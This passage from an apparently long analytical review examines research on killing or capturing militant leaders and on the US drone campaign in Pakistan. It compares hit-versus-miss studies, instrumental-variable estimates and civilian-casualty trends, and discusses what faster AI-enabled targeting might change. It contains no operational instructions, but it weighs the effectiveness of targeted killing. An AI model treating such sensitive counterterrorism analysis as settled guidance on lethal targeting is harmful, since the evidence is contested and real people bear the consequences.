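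Price also found that groups were more likely to end when their leaders left in other ways. In the year of the change, groups whose leader resigned were 4.7 times more likely to end, and groups that threw their leader out were 5.8 times more likely, compared with 7.2 for killing or capture. The differences between these ratios are too small to be reliable. Price finds the results encouraging because a government might get the same effect by provoking a feud inside the group. But people often resign from or take over organisations that are already in trouble, and some of the leaders in his data left because they had signed a ceasefire and gone into politics. In those cases, the leader's departure and the group's end may be the same event. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) instead uses failed attempts on leaders as the comparison.

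### The theory of organizational resilience

Jordan explains why some groups survive the loss of a leader with a theory of organizational resilience. She attributes resilience to bureaucracy and popular support in her 2014 article, *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, and adds ideology in her book.

A bureaucratic group gives its members defined duties and follows written or customary rules, so when a commander dies, they know who takes over and what the job involves. Popular support provides money, hiding places and recruits, whoever is in charge. Ideology matters because some beliefs need a particular person to explain them. Separatism does not, because its followers wanted independence before the leader emerged, and Jordan thinks the same holds for religious movements whose ideas are already rooted in the community. Age and size matter mainly because older and larger groups are more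 likely to have developed a bureaucracy.

Hamas fits the theory well. It has departments, runs social services and has many supporters, and it outlived all 81 of those losses. Austin Long, another political scientist, reached a similar view by studying the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Assessing the Success of Leadership Targeting*, he argues that the key variable is institutionalization, roughly how far an organisation runs on procedures rather than individuals. He applies this to both sides, so it should also predict which of the insurgents' opponents can survive losing leaders to insurgent attacks. In *The Islamic State's War Machine*, Long presents that group as the clearest case of an organisation that can absorb severe losses and keep fighting.

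The Islamic State also shows how a group can become resilient. Whiteside recounts in Tankel's roundtable that after an American air strike killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a controversial foreigner, in 2006, his followers replaced him with a little-known Iraqi administrator. They also adopted rules of succession that attached authority to the office rather than the man. When Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died in 2019, the group announced a successor without revealing his identity, and none of its provinces abroad broke away.

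In the same roundtable, Megan Stewart offers this kind of adaptation as a rival explanation for Jordan's findings. Islamist and separatist groups may be more resilient because governments have attacked their leaders more often, giving them more practice at surviving, rather than because they are tougher by nature. This matters for policy because Jordan's account implies that a government can judge in advance, from a group's type, whether decapitation will work. If Stewart is right, the group learns to withstand decapitation through the campaign itself.

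### Price's case for dependence on leaders

Price starts from the opposite intuition, that terrorist leaders are hard to replace. Terrorist groups are violent, so they need someone who can persuade people to risk death, and few people can. The groups are also secret, so their leaders avoid writing things down and often avoid training deputies, who might betray or replace them. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared nobody to command in his absence. Abu Nidal, who led a Palestinian group, had 170 of his own followers murdered in one night because he suspected a plot.

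On this account, leaders of terrorist groups are also harder to replace because their groups exist for a cause rather than for profit. A drug cartel can always find someone who wants to be rich, which would explain why Pablo Escobar's death in 1993 did so little to the cocaine trade. By contrast, Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, lost more than 90 percent of its members after Japanese police arrested its leader.

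Jordan objects that if being violent, secret and devoted to a cause makes a group fragile, then every terrorist group should be fragile, and the theory cannot explain why some collapse and others last for decades. She adds that many groups keep records and train successors despite the danger, and that some pay their members. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)*, takes a middle position. He argues that a leader may provide inspiration, operational direction, both or neither, so what a group loses depends on what he was doing for it. A group may therefore cope better with losing a founder whose writings everyone has read than with losing an obscure planner.

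Both supporters and critics of decapitation can cite the Shining Path. Supporters credit Guzmán's arrest in 1992 with breaking the movement. Jordan dates its significant decline to the arrest of a later leader in 1999, and thinks the group was vulnerable by then because it had lost popular support.

Jordan and Price may disagree less about religious groups than they seem to. Jordan finds these groups resilient, while Price writes that, after losing a leader, they were almost five times more likely to end than nationalist groups. But in Price's model, religious groups in general were about 77 percent less likely to end. If the fivefold figure is the model's extra term for religious groups that lost a leader, as his description suggests, the two effects have to be multiplied. The result is 0.23 × 5, or about 1.15, which means that a religious group that lost its leader was about as likely to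 end as a nationalist group that lost one.

His raw counts are consistent with that reading. By 2008, fewer than half of the religious groups that lost a leader had ended, compared with nearly two-thirds of the nationalist ones. Among groups that kept their leaders, less than a quarter of the religious ones had ended, compared with about 60 percent of the nationalist ones. Losing a leader was associated with a much larger increase in the share of religious groups that had ended, but from a much lower base. Both authors can be right about survival, but they still differ about attacks. In Jordan's data, Islamist groups that lost leaders were more likely to step up their activity than groups that had not.

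Price and Jordan agree that decapitation does little to old groups. Price puts the hazard ratio at 8.8 in a group's first year and finds that it halves in about ten years. He says there may be no effect at around twenty years, and Jordan found a similar threshold in her 2009 data. Price's formula, e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is the group's age in years, gives a ratio of about 2 at twenty years and reaches 1 only at nearly thirty. So his claim about twenty years presumably reflects how uncertain the estimate has become by then, not a finding that the effect is zero.

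### Whether other groups take the hint

All of these comparisons assume that killing one group's leader affects only that group. If the killing also frightened other groups into being more cautious, the comparisons would wrongly count those groups as unaffected and understate the effect of decapitation.

*Killing Two Birds with One Stone?* (Tominaga 2016) tests whether a group's behaviour changes after a similar group loses a leader. It uses spatial models, which were designed to measure how events in one place affect neighbouring places, but replaces geographical distance with similarity between groups. According to PoliSciData's summary of the 2018 version, captures send a stronger signal than killings, and so do losses suffered by a group's allies. Targeted killing, often by drone, does not appear to reduce militant operations overall. A capture is usually riskier for the government than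 a drone strike, so it may be stronger evidence of the government's determination.

Price did not find a reliable difference between how killing and capturing a leader affect the group itself. Together, the two results give some reason to prefer arrest where possible, and software that locates a leader can help with an arrest as well as a strike.

### Where finding leaders sooner would help

If the effect of losing a leader depends on the type of group, AI that finds leaders faster should help most against young groups with one dominant leader and no plan for replacing him, and do little against some others. By Price's formula, removing the leader in a group's third year rather than its ninth raises the hazard ratio from about 4.9 to 7.6. Removing him six months sooner raises it by only about 4 percent, and removing him an hour sooner makes a negligible difference unless he would otherwise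 have escaped.

These are also the groups about which a government has the least data. A model that looks for people who resemble known members needs a fair number of them to learn from, and a group of forty people in its second year may not provide enough. Governments have years of intercepted calls and drone footage from old, large groups. AI is probably best at finding people in the organisations that both authors expect to survive the loss of a leader. Israel and the United States have used it against Hamas and the Islamic State, and Jordan's data suggest that decapitation is unlikely to have much effect on either.

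Defenders of faster targeting can reply that these groups lost leaders slowly enough to replace them. Jordan's 81 incidents against Hamas span nearly thirty years, fewer than three a year. Price's data end in 2008 and Jordan's in 2016, before either country had begun using AI-enabled targeting in operations, so neither dataset can show what happens to a group like Hamas when it loses leaders much faster.

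## Strikes that killed a leader compared with strikes that missed

*Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compares assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Attempts tend to happen at tense moments, so their timing isn't random, but whether an attempt kills the leader has little to do with politics. What happened after the failed attempts therefore shows roughly what would have happened after the successful ones if the leader had lived. The same comparison can help researchers avoid attributing a terrorist group's decline to the loss of its leader when the group would have declined anyway.

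Researchers have since applied this hit-or-miss design to armed groups, and the two most detailed studies point in opposite directions.

### Insurgent leaders from 1975 to 2003

For *Does Decapitation Work?*, the political scientist Patrick Johnston collected data on 118 attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Forty-six succeeded. Johnston also gives historical examples of how much luck can matter. In 1916, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it but became only slightly ill.

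Johnston checked whether luck decided the outcomes in his data by comparing the years before successful and failed attempts on six characteristics, such as the country's wealth, the size of its army and the height of the terrain. Only population differed noticeably. But none of the six characteristics reflects how the war was going, and a government that is close to winning probably has more informers and strikes more accurately. Success also wasn't purely luck because it depended on the method. Raids and sweeps removed the leader 64 percent of the time, and bombs only 29 percent, but his main results barely change when he takes the method into account.

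A successful attempt raised the chance that the campaign ended that year by 27 percentage points compared with a failed one, and the chance that the government won it by 32 points. These are large effects, because in an average year in the data, a campaign had about a 9 percent chance of ending and a 5 percent chance of ending in a government victory.

Some of the effect may be a matter of definition, because an army that overruns an insurgency's last stronghold can kill or capture the leader as it wins the war. Johnston's list of successes includes Velupillai Prabhakaran of the Tamil Tigers, whom Sri Lankan troops killed in 2009 as they took the last of his territory. That case falls after the years Johnston analysed, but earlier ones could be similar.

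His results on violence are less stable. With only basic controls, successful attempts had no clear effect on deaths or attacks, and the estimate for attacks was a slight increase. Once he added controls for region and method, the estimates implied about 86 percent fewer deaths and half as many attacks. If chance alone decided which attempts succeeded, adding controls shouldn't change the estimates this much, although some change is normal with only about a hundred cases.

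Johnston also found that killing a leader raised the chance of victory by 37 percentage points, while capturing one raised it by only 7, which is indistinguishable from zero. This goes against the common view that captures are worth more because prisoners can provide intelligence. But he compared years with a killing or capture to years that mostly had no attempt, so this result is weaker evidence than a comparison of successful and failed attempts.

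### Drone strikes in Pakistan

In *Leadership Matters*, Abrahms and Mierau (2017) applied the design to strikes in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. They found that after strikes that killed a leader, groups shifted their violence from military to civilian targets. They attributed this to the growing influence of junior members, as principal-agent theory would predict.

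According to Rigterink, their data for Pakistan were seriously limited because the source combined several distinct Taliban organisations. This forced them to treat every group in the region as one, in a single series that stopped in 2011. If drones became more accurate while the war was worsening for other reasons, such a series would show more violence after hits than after misses, even if the hits had no effect.

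Rigterink therefore built her own dataset from 443 accounts of drone strikes between 2004 and 2015, collected by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation. The accounts name a "leader" as the target of 137 strikes. She suspected that reports overstate the rank of people who have been killed, so she kept only the strikes whose target is also listed as a leader by a Stanford University project on militant groups. That left 45 strikes, of which 15 killed the leader and 30 missed. The dataset covers thirteen groups, but the 45 strikes targeted only five of them: al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban, the Afghan Taliban, the Haqqani network and Harkat-ul-Jihad al-Islami.

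Her method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group's attacks after a hit with the change after a miss. If one group goes from 10 attacks a month to 15 after a hit, and another goes from 10 to 12 after a miss, the estimated effect of the hit is three extra attacks a month. She also adjusts for each group's usual level of violence and for anything that affected all thirteen groups in a given month. The groups' attacks followed similar trends before hits and before misses.

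Attacks were 47.7 percent higher in the second month after a hit than after a miss, 70.3 percent higher in the third and 52.5 percent higher in the sixth. The average after a miss was seven attacks a month. The table shows her estimates for different kinds of attack as approximate percentages. Asterisks mark those that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Months after the hit | All attacks | Unclaimed | Claimed | Private targets | Military targets |
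|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +23% | +22% | +43% | +10% | +39% |
| 2 | +48%* | +41% | +31% | +4% | +80%* |
| 3 | +70%* | +55%* | +93%* | +48%* | +72%* |
| 4 | +13% | +3% | +31% | +23% | +7% |
| 5 | +10% | +7% | +22% | +27% | +12% |
| 6 | +53%* | +68%* | +29% | +49%* | +70%* |

The groups do not seem to have simply brought forward attacks they had already planned. The first attack came about 13 days sooner after a hit than after a miss, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and attacks did not fall significantly below normal in later months.

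Rigterink thinks the best explanation is that new leaders have less control over their men. The rise in unclaimed attacks supports this, as does her evidence on splits within groups. She had no direct record of splits, so she treated the first attack by a small affiliated group as a sign of one. These first attacks were 9 percentage points more likely in the third month after a hit and 14 points more likely in the fifth, but less likely in the first. Infighting also rose in the third month, but she urges caution because the dataset contains only forty instances of it.

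She also reports a rise in attacks on civilian targets, but this adds almost nothing to the main result because nearly every attack in her data counts as having a civilian target (an average of 5.06 out of 5.07 a month). Attacks on private targets, a narrower and more informative category, also rose. But attacks on military targets rose by at least as much, so the groups did not make the shift from military to civilian targets that Abrahms and Mierau found.

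The increases in claimed attacks and in attacks on soldiers are consistent with signalling or revenge. Claimed attacks were already about 74 percent higher in the month of the strike. Rigterink accepts that signalling may be part of the explanation, but argues that it can't account for the unclaimed attacks, the splits or the infighting.

### Al-Qaeda's foreign branches

The main result depends heavily on which attacks count as al-Qaeda's. Rigterink attributes 1,849 attacks to it, including 907 by its branch in the Arabian Peninsula, 637 by its branch in Iraq and only 30 by the core organisation. When she counts just the core and the branch in the Indian subcontinent, which leaves 44 attacks, she finds no significant increase in any month and a slight fall in three.

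She includes the branches because some of their leaders spent time in Pakistan, al-Qaeda's leaders there at least tried to control them, and the United States carried out the strikes partly to reduce the branches' attacks. However, Modern War Institute's *Do Targeted Strikes Work?* describes al-Qaeda as a network whose affiliates follow the leadership's general guidelines but don't need its instruction to attack. If that is right, killing a leader in Waziristan may have little effect on the branch in Yemen.

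Rigterink's list of targets adds to the doubt. Three of the six al-Qaeda leaders killed belonged to the branch in the Indian subcontinent, and it is hard to see why their deaths would lead to attacks in Yemen or Algeria. Yet almost all of the overall increase in attacks came from outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. She suggests that a new leader has the most trouble controlling operatives who are far away. The wars in Yemen and Iraq may also have been escalating for unrelated reasons in the years when hits became more common. Her results hold up when she allows each group its own steady trend, but wars seldom escalate steadily, so this check may not rule out that explanation.

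The same problem affects her finding that hits had the largest effect on groups with strong central control. Only al-Qaeda and the Afghan Taliban qualify, and the Afghan Taliban contribute one hit and one miss.

Without the foreign branches, the study would suggest that killing leaders made no difference to the number of attacks. That is a weaker conclusion than hers, but it still doesn't support the claim that killing leaders reduces violence.

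### How random is a hit?

Most of the misses in Pakistan seem to have happened by chance. The leader had already left, had not yet arrived or was only wounded, or the press reported his death and he later turned up alive. Rigterink compared hits and misses on about forty characteristics, including the district, the type of target, earlier drone strikes and recent action by the Pakistani army. Of the characteristics that preceded the strike, only the date clearly differed. But with only 45 strikes, even large differences can fail to reach statistical significance. The misses killed more people, an average of 13 by the lower estimates, compared with fewer than six for the hits.

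The average miss was in 2010 and the average hit in 2012, which is a real problem for the comparison. The gap arises partly because drones can miss a leader many times but kill him only once, after all the misses. Qari Hussain of the Pakistani Taliban survived five strikes before the sixth killed him. Policy may also have played a part. *Double Standards* (2021) examines the American requirement of "near certainty" for strikes in Pakistan, which was meant to protect civilians. A rule like that could raise the hit rate by ruling out doubtful shots, and then the hits and misses would no longer come from the same kind of attempt. Rigterink's adjustment for each month is a considerable improvement on a single series because it removes changes that affected all the groups equally, but it does not remove changes that affected only some of them.

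The misses may also have effects of their own. A leader who escapes a missile has good reason to hide, which could reduce attacks and make the hits look worse by comparison. Rigterink finds no significant change after misses in her main analysis. But when she follows the groups for fifteen months, attacks dip in the early months after a miss. The change is significant in only a few months, including the third, when the gap between hits and misses is widest. Misses that kill bystanders could instead provoke attacks, which would make the hits look better.

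Errors in the reports also matter. When Rigterink used all 137 strikes on supposed leaders, only the second month still showed a significant rise. Journalists might also pay more attention to a group whose leader has just died, but she simulated this and found it unlikely to explain her results. For this bias alone to reliably produce even one of her three results, the press would have had to report every attack after a hit and only about 65 percent of attacks after a miss.

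Even if chance determines whether a strike hits, governments don't choose at random when to strike. Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how* cites Rigterink, Johnston and Abrahms to support treating the timing of strikes as if it were random. But their evidence concerns only what happens after a missile is launched, and Johnston writes that governments often target leaders when those governments are already more likely to win or lose.

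### Why Johnston and Rigterink disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A group could attack more often for six months after its leader's death and still be more likely to lose the war. Rigterink finds no effect beyond the seventh month, but says her study cannot rule out a slower decline. She adds that the groups showed little sign of decline, since their attacks increased more than eightfold between 2004 and 2015.

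This can't be the whole explanation, because Johnston also counted attacks and found fewer, at least with controls. But he counted them by calendar year, so if soldiers killed a leader in November, most of the attacks counted for that year happened while the leader was still alive.

The two also studied leaders of different rank. Johnston included only top leaders, whereas just two of Rigterink's fifteen hits killed someone who had ever been first in command. Her study is mainly about senior deputies, and Jordan's data suggest that losing a deputy reduces attacks less than losing the top leader.

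The most important difference is probably the kind of war. Most of Johnston's governments were fighting at home, with soldiers and police who could move in while the insurgents were disorganized. He concludes that decapitation works better as part of a wider campaign than by itself. In Pakistan, the CIA was firing from the air into areas where the state had little presence, and the Pakistani army was often not fighting the same group at the time. Johnston's data contain only ten removals of Islamist leaders and no Islamist insurgencies from after September 2001, so he warns against extending his findings to those insurgencies.

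The age of the groups is a less convincing explanation. According to an article in Lawfare, killing leaders works best early in a group's life, and al-Qaeda was already mature when American strikes began in 2002. Price and Jordan would agree, but Johnston's results suggest the opposite. Removing the leader raised the chance of victory by about 46 percentage points in campaigns that had lasted more than ten years, an estimate based on only 27 cases, compared with 28 points in shorter campaigns.

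### Better aim and more attempts

Comparing hits with misses measures the effect of turning a miss into a hit, which is what more accurate targeting is supposed to do. Taken literally, Johnston's estimate means that turning ten misses into hits would end almost three more campaigns that year. Rigterink's means that each miss turned into a hit would lead to about 15 more attacks over six months.

The design cannot measure the effect of making more attempts. Let n be the number of attempts and q the share that hit. H is the number of attacks that a hit adds, compared with no attempt at all, and M is the number that a miss adds. The total effect on violence is:

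n[qH + (1 − q)M]

Better aim raises q, the share of strikes that kill the leader. Whether this helps or harms depends on H − M, the effect of a hit minus the effect of a miss, which is what these studies estimate. A faster tempo raises n, the number of strikes, and the result depends on H and M separately, not just on the difference between them.

Suppose a hit leads to three more attacks than a miss does (H − M = 3), and a third of attempts hit. If a hit adds three attacks and a miss adds none, each further attempt adds one attack on average. If a hit adds none and a miss prevents three, because the leader goes into hiding, each further attempt prevents two on average. A study comparing hits with misses would find the same difference in both cases, even though more frequent attempts would be harmful in the first case and useful in the second.

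Johnston and Rigterink both tried to estimate the effect of misses alone and found little. To do this, they had to compare misses with periods when nobody attempted a strike. Governments choose those periods, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of kills with misses. But it is more relevant to AI, because most of the claims made for AI are about tempo.

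## Studies of the whole US drone campaign in Pakistan

Rigterink's comparison of hits and misses uses 45 strikes, but the CIA carried out more than 400 in Pakistan. Other researchers have studied whether violence rose or fell with the number of strikes over the whole campaign, which is closer to the question of how a faster pace of strikes would affect violence. Their estimates range from a drop of about half in attacks in the affected area to an increase that accounts for up to a fifth of all terrorist attacks in the country.

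The first strike killed a Taliban leader, Nek Muhammad, in June 2004. Strikes were rare until 2008, peaked at 122 in 2010 and fell to 48 in 2012. Nearly all hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a mountainous region on the Afghan border with about three million people. About 70 percent hit one of its seven districts, North Waziristan. Pakistan permitted no American ground troops or other American air strikes there. Researchers therefore have to separate the effects of the drone strikes from those of the Pakistani army's offensives, but not from those of a wider American war.

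### Week by week in the tribal areas

Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, counted weekly drone strikes and terrorist attacks in each of the seven districts from January 2007 to September 2011. They asked whether a district had fewer attacks than usual in a week with a strike, after allowing for anything that affected all seven districts that week. Rigterink made the same kind of adjustment for groups and months rather than districts and weeks.

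This comparison shows cause and effect only if the exact week of a strike is largely due to chance. Johnston and Sarbahi give several reasons to think it is. Cloud can hide a target, commanders may need the drone in another country, and the officials who must authorise a strike work office hours.

An additional strike reduced the expected number of attacks in a district from 0.88 a week to 0.68, a drop of about 23 percent. Johnston and Sarbahi call this a fall of about five percentage points, but percentage points don't apply to a count of attacks. The number of people killed or injured fell from 2.77 to 1.73. Attacks fell further when a strike killed a leader, the opposite of Rigterink's result.

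The main weakness is that Johnston and Sarbahi compared strikes and attacks within the same week. If a drone strikes on a Friday after four quiet days, those quiet days count towards the strike's effect. Militants may also be easier to hit when they are travelling or meeting, and they may carry out fewer attacks at those times anyway. Johnston and Sarbahi found no reliable change in the number of attacks over the following five weeks, so their result depends on the week of the strike.

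They also checked whether militants had moved their attacks elsewhere, and found no reliable increase within 150 kilometres, which is well short of Lahore and Karachi.

### The effect of having drones overhead

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, estimated the effect of the whole drone programme rather than of individual strikes. They used details of the cooperation between the United States and Pakistan to compare areas where drones could fly with areas where they could not. In the year before the programme, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month.

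The damage from the strikes was too small to explain such a large drop. Mir and Moore attribute much of the drop to anticipation. Insurgents who feared drones moved around less, communicated less and trusted one another less, which made attacks harder to organise.

Displacement could exaggerate this result. If five attacks a month move from the area under the drones to the comparison area, the first area has five fewer attacks and the second has five more. The comparison then shows a reduction of ten attacks a month, although the total hasn't changed.

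### Wind as an instrument

Studies that count attacks across the whole country are less favourable to the strikes. Jaeger and Siddique (2018) used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each side's violence from the recent violence of both. According to Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, Jaeger and Siddique found that Taliban attacks rose in the first week after a strike and fell in the second. Militants may therefore have brought forward some attacks they would have carried out anyway.

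Mahmood and Jetter argue that this kind of study cannot establish cause and effect, because attacks may also affect strikes. For example, Pakistani intelligence is thought to have shared information about militants with the Americans. A leadership dispute might also make a militant group both easier to find and less able to attack, which is the same problem Price faced.

To address this problem, they used wind as an instrumental variable. Drones are much lighter than fighter jets, and an American military guide gives 15 knots as the strongest crosswind in which a typical drone can operate. Gusts in Miran Shah, the main town of North Waziristan, exceeded that speed on almost a quarter of the days from 2006 to 2016. Wind there could plausibly affect a bombing in Lahore only by affecting the drones.

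Mahmood and Jetter found no clear relationship between the 420 strikes in those years and later attacks until they used the instrument, which led them to conclude that strikes increased terrorism. The published version, *Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023), attributes up to 19 percent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan and more than 3,000 deaths to drone strikes. It also finds that anti-American protests increased after strikes, as did both negative and positive emotion in newspaper articles about drones.

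The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. In the 2019 version, each strike causes more than four extra attacks a day for a week. At that rate, 420 strikes would have caused more than 11,760 attacks, but Pakistan had only about 11,450 in those eleven years. That version also gives the share of attacks caused by strikes as 16 percent, which fits about four extra attacks per strike in total, not per day. The published version's main estimate is lower, at 2.9. If that is also a daily figure, strikes would have caused about three-quarters of all attacks, not 19 percent.

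### Re-running the wind study

*Comment on “Gone with the Wind”* (Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with the original data and reproduced every table and figure exactly. It then made four changes to test whether the main result held.

They first removed all the control variables, such as the season, recent attacks and Pakistani army operations, and the estimated effect of a strike rose from 2.9 to 7.5. Running the original analysis in different software gave 2.9 again, and letting an algorithm choose the controls gave 2.6. All these estimates were statistically significant.

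The remaining change added year effects, which compare each day only with other days in the same year. The estimate became −3.7, meaning that strikes appeared to reduce attacks, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Estimates over periods of three, six and fourteen days were also negative and equally inconclusive.

This happened because wind no longer predicted strikes. The instrumental-variable estimate divides the change in attacks associated with wind by the change in strikes associated with wind. In the original analysis, each extra kilometre per hour of wind was associated with 0.0028 fewer strikes a day. With year effects, it was associated with 0.0006 more, and the margin of error included zero, so the division could give almost any answer.

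The first-stage F-statistic measures how well the instrument predicts the strikes, and researchers usually want it to be at least 10. The statistic fell from 19.4 to 1.06.

The original relationship between wind and strikes therefore came mostly from differences between years. Calmer years had more strikes, but within a year, calm days did not reliably have more strikes than windy ones. In 2013 and 2014, windier days tended to have more strikes.

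This removes the main advantage of using wind. The weather on a given day is close to random, but the data cover only eleven years, and those years also differed in American policy and in the strength of the Pakistani Taliban. The original analysis controlled for a steady trend over time, but the campaign grew until 2010 and then shrank, which a straight line cannot fit.

Given the findings of Haddad and colleagues, the wind study no longer provides good evidence that drone strikes increase terrorism. But they have not ruled out that strikes cause terrorism, because year effects remove some real information along with the confounders, and a weak instrument can mask a real effect as easily as it can produce a false one.

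### Cloud, rain and a closed base

Saeed and Spagat, in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, used a similar method but looked only at suicide bombings, from July 2008 to the end of 2016. One source of variation was the weather, because cloud and rain interfere with a drone's cameras and with the lasers that guide its missiles. The other was the closure of Shamsi, a Pakistani air base from which the Americans flew drones. Pakistan demanded that they leave after NATO forces accidentally killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011.

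They estimated that each strike in North Waziristan caused about 0.4 extra suicide bombings in the same week, and more than one within a month. From the weekly estimates, they attributed 27 to 33 percent of all suicide bombings in the period to drone strikes. Saeed and Spagat's 2025 revision lowers this to 18 to 26 percent.

The monthly estimates in the earlier version are too large to take literally. They reach about 1.6 bombings per strike, or about 480 for roughly 300 strikes, but only about 407 bombings occurred. One likely reason is that the month after a strike often contained several others, so the estimates may attribute the effects of all of them to the first.

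The same question applies to the replication of the wind study, because Saeed and Spagat did not include a full set of year effects either. They controlled separately for 2011, 2012 and 2013, but left out the other years because those overlapped with army offensives they had already controlled for.

Cloud and rain vary from week to week, so they could in principle hold up better than wind did when year effects are included. But the results depend mostly on the base closure, which scored 29 in a test of whether each instrument adds anything, compared with 6 for the combined measure of cloud and rain. The closure happened only once, so using it is essentially a before-and-after comparison. It also came during a crisis between the two governments, when Pakistan might have changed how it dealt with militants, and strikes had been declining since 2010.

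The existing controls absorb most of the weeks after the closure, so in the estimates that include them, the closure's effect depends on little more than the last five weeks of 2011 and the first months of 2014. With a full set of year effects, it would depend only on those five weeks in 2011. A better test would compare weeks within the same year using only cloud and rain, but the main estimates all rely on the closure as well.

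The 2025 revision also proposes an explanation for the bombings: militants prepared suicide attacks in advance and approved them as visible replies to drone strikes. The attacks mostly hit security targets, and the response was particularly large when a strike killed a leader. Both findings fit the signalling models.

### How far the results can be reconciled

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things.

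| Study | Comparison | Violence counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Weeks with and without strikes | Attacks in the same district and week | About 23% fewer |
| Mir and Moore | Areas with and without drones | Monthly attacks in the affected area | 9–13 fewer, from about 21 |
| Jaeger and Siddique | Successive weeks after a strike | Taliban attacks across Pakistan | More in the first week, fewer in the second |
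| Mahmood and Jetter | Windy and calm days | Terrorist attacks across Pakistan | Up to 19% due to strikes, but no clear effect with year effects |
| Saeed and Spagat (2025) | Cloudy and clear weeks, and before and after a base closure | Suicide bombings across Pakistan | 18–26% due to strikes |

Strikes could reduce violence nearby and increase it elsewhere. Militants in North Waziristan may have to hide, while members of their group in a city are free to retaliate. *The drawbacks of drones*, co-written by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, argues that drone strikes encourage militants to move their operations to cities. Saeed and Spagat found that most of the extra suicide bombings occurred between 100 and 300 kilometres from North Waziristan.

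That range overlaps the area in which Johnston and Sarbahi looked for displaced attacks and found none. The results may differ because Johnston and Sarbahi focused on violence against civilians, whereas the bombings in the other study mostly hit security forces.

Timing could explain another part of the disagreement. If militants already have a bomber ready, a drone strike may only change when he attacks. Attacks would then rise in the days after the strike, but the total for the year would not. Jaeger and Siddique's results fit this pattern. Saeed and Spagat's do not, because their estimates keep growing over four weeks, though the clustering of strikes makes those longer estimates hard to trust. If their theory about bombings prepared in advance is right, some of the 18 to 26 percent would probably have happened anyway on a different date.

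When judging AI, the most important distinction is between the effect of one more strike and the effect of the whole programme. Militants who expect strikes can change their behaviour even when none occur, so counting strikes is a poor way to measure the programme's effect. According to Saeed and Spagat, Mir and Moore attribute 75 percent of that effect to anticipation. That would be about 7 to 10 of the 9 to 13 attacks prevented each month.

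Mir and Moore could be right about the programme even if striking more often would be a mistake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that fear of drones prevents ten attacks a month and that each of five monthly strikes provokes one. The programme then prevents five attacks a month overall, even though each strike adds one. If better software doubles the number of strikes to ten without making militants more afraid, the benefit disappears. A force might do better to use the software for surveillance and strike only often enough to keep the threat credible.

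*Drone Strikes and Evidence-Based Counterterrorism* (Regan, 2022), a broader review drawing on more than 60 studies of targeted strikes, supports part of this account. Regan concludes that strikes can reduce terrorist attacks in the areas struck for one to four weeks, but that in Pakistan this required constant surveillance and persistent strikes. He describes the evidence on retaliation as mixed and reports that strikes had no discernible effect on the number of attacks by al-Qaeda as a whole.

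Four weeks is longer than Johnston and Sarbahi's results support, since they show no reliable effect after the first week. Regan also wrote before Haddad and colleagues published their replication, which further weakens the evidence that strikes provoke retaliation. Existing studies therefore support a local, temporary reduction in violence more strongly than an increase across the country, which is plausible but not established.

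### Fewer civilian deaths per strike

Data from the same campaign provide some evidence on whether strikes became more precise, and why. The figures below come from Saeed and Spagat's summary of a database kept by New America, a Washington think tank. Other organisations' totals differ.

| | Under Bush | Under Obama |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 48 | 353 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 2.4–2.9 | 0.4–0.5 |
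| Militants killed per strike | 4.5–6.8 | 4.7–7.6 |
| Militant leaders killed per strike | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As the campaign grew, each strike killed about as many militants as before but only half as many leaders, as the theory of a shrinking target list predicts. The CIA also made more use of "signature strikes", which target people for behaving like militants, even when the attacker does not know who they are. Critics say Israel uses Lavender in a similar way, although in signature strikes human observers did the matching.

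Civilian deaths per strike fell by more than 80 percent over the same period. Better technology may be one reason, because the CIA began using Reaper drones, which can carry more precise missiles than the older Predators.

Another is a change in the rules. In May 2013, President Obama announced that strikes outside declared war zones would require "near certainty" that no civilians would die. *Double Standards*, by Paul Lushenko, Shyam Raman and Sarah Kreps, examines whether this policy reduced civilian casualties in Pakistan. According to Regan, they suggest the government had followed the standard for some time before the speech, and find that casualties declined from July 2011.

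If the decline in deaths was abrupt, a new rule explains it more easily than new equipment, which usually arrives gradually. But this argument needs independent evidence that the rule took effect in July 2011, because the same fall in deaths can't be used both to date the rule and to show that it worked.

The number of strikes was also falling by then, which would reduce total deaths under any rule. Regan's figures avoid that problem because they give civilians as a share of all casualties. He calculates from New America's data that the share fell from 11.2 percent in 2002–2012 to 3.5 percent in 2013–2020. In data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, it fell from 23.3 percent to 4.4 percent.

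Even a falling share doesn't show that the rule caused the fall, since a slower campaign also gives analysts more time to watch each target. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Regan argues that precision depends on an organisation's procedures as well as its technology. To reduce civilian deaths, a military has to collect accurate casualty data, find out what went wrong and change how it operates.

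## Captured documents, interviews, surveys and phone records

Attack counts leave out much of what strikes do. In 2010, al-Qaeda's leaders discussed a large attack inside the United States, but Osama bin Laden rejected both men suggested to run it. No dataset of attacks records this, because no attack took place. The counts also can't show whether commanders have stopped meeting, whether villagers still let fighters stay, or how many families have left. Researchers have looked for this information in al-Qaeda's letters, in interviews and surveys, and in the records of a Yemeni phone company.

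### Al-Qaeda's letters

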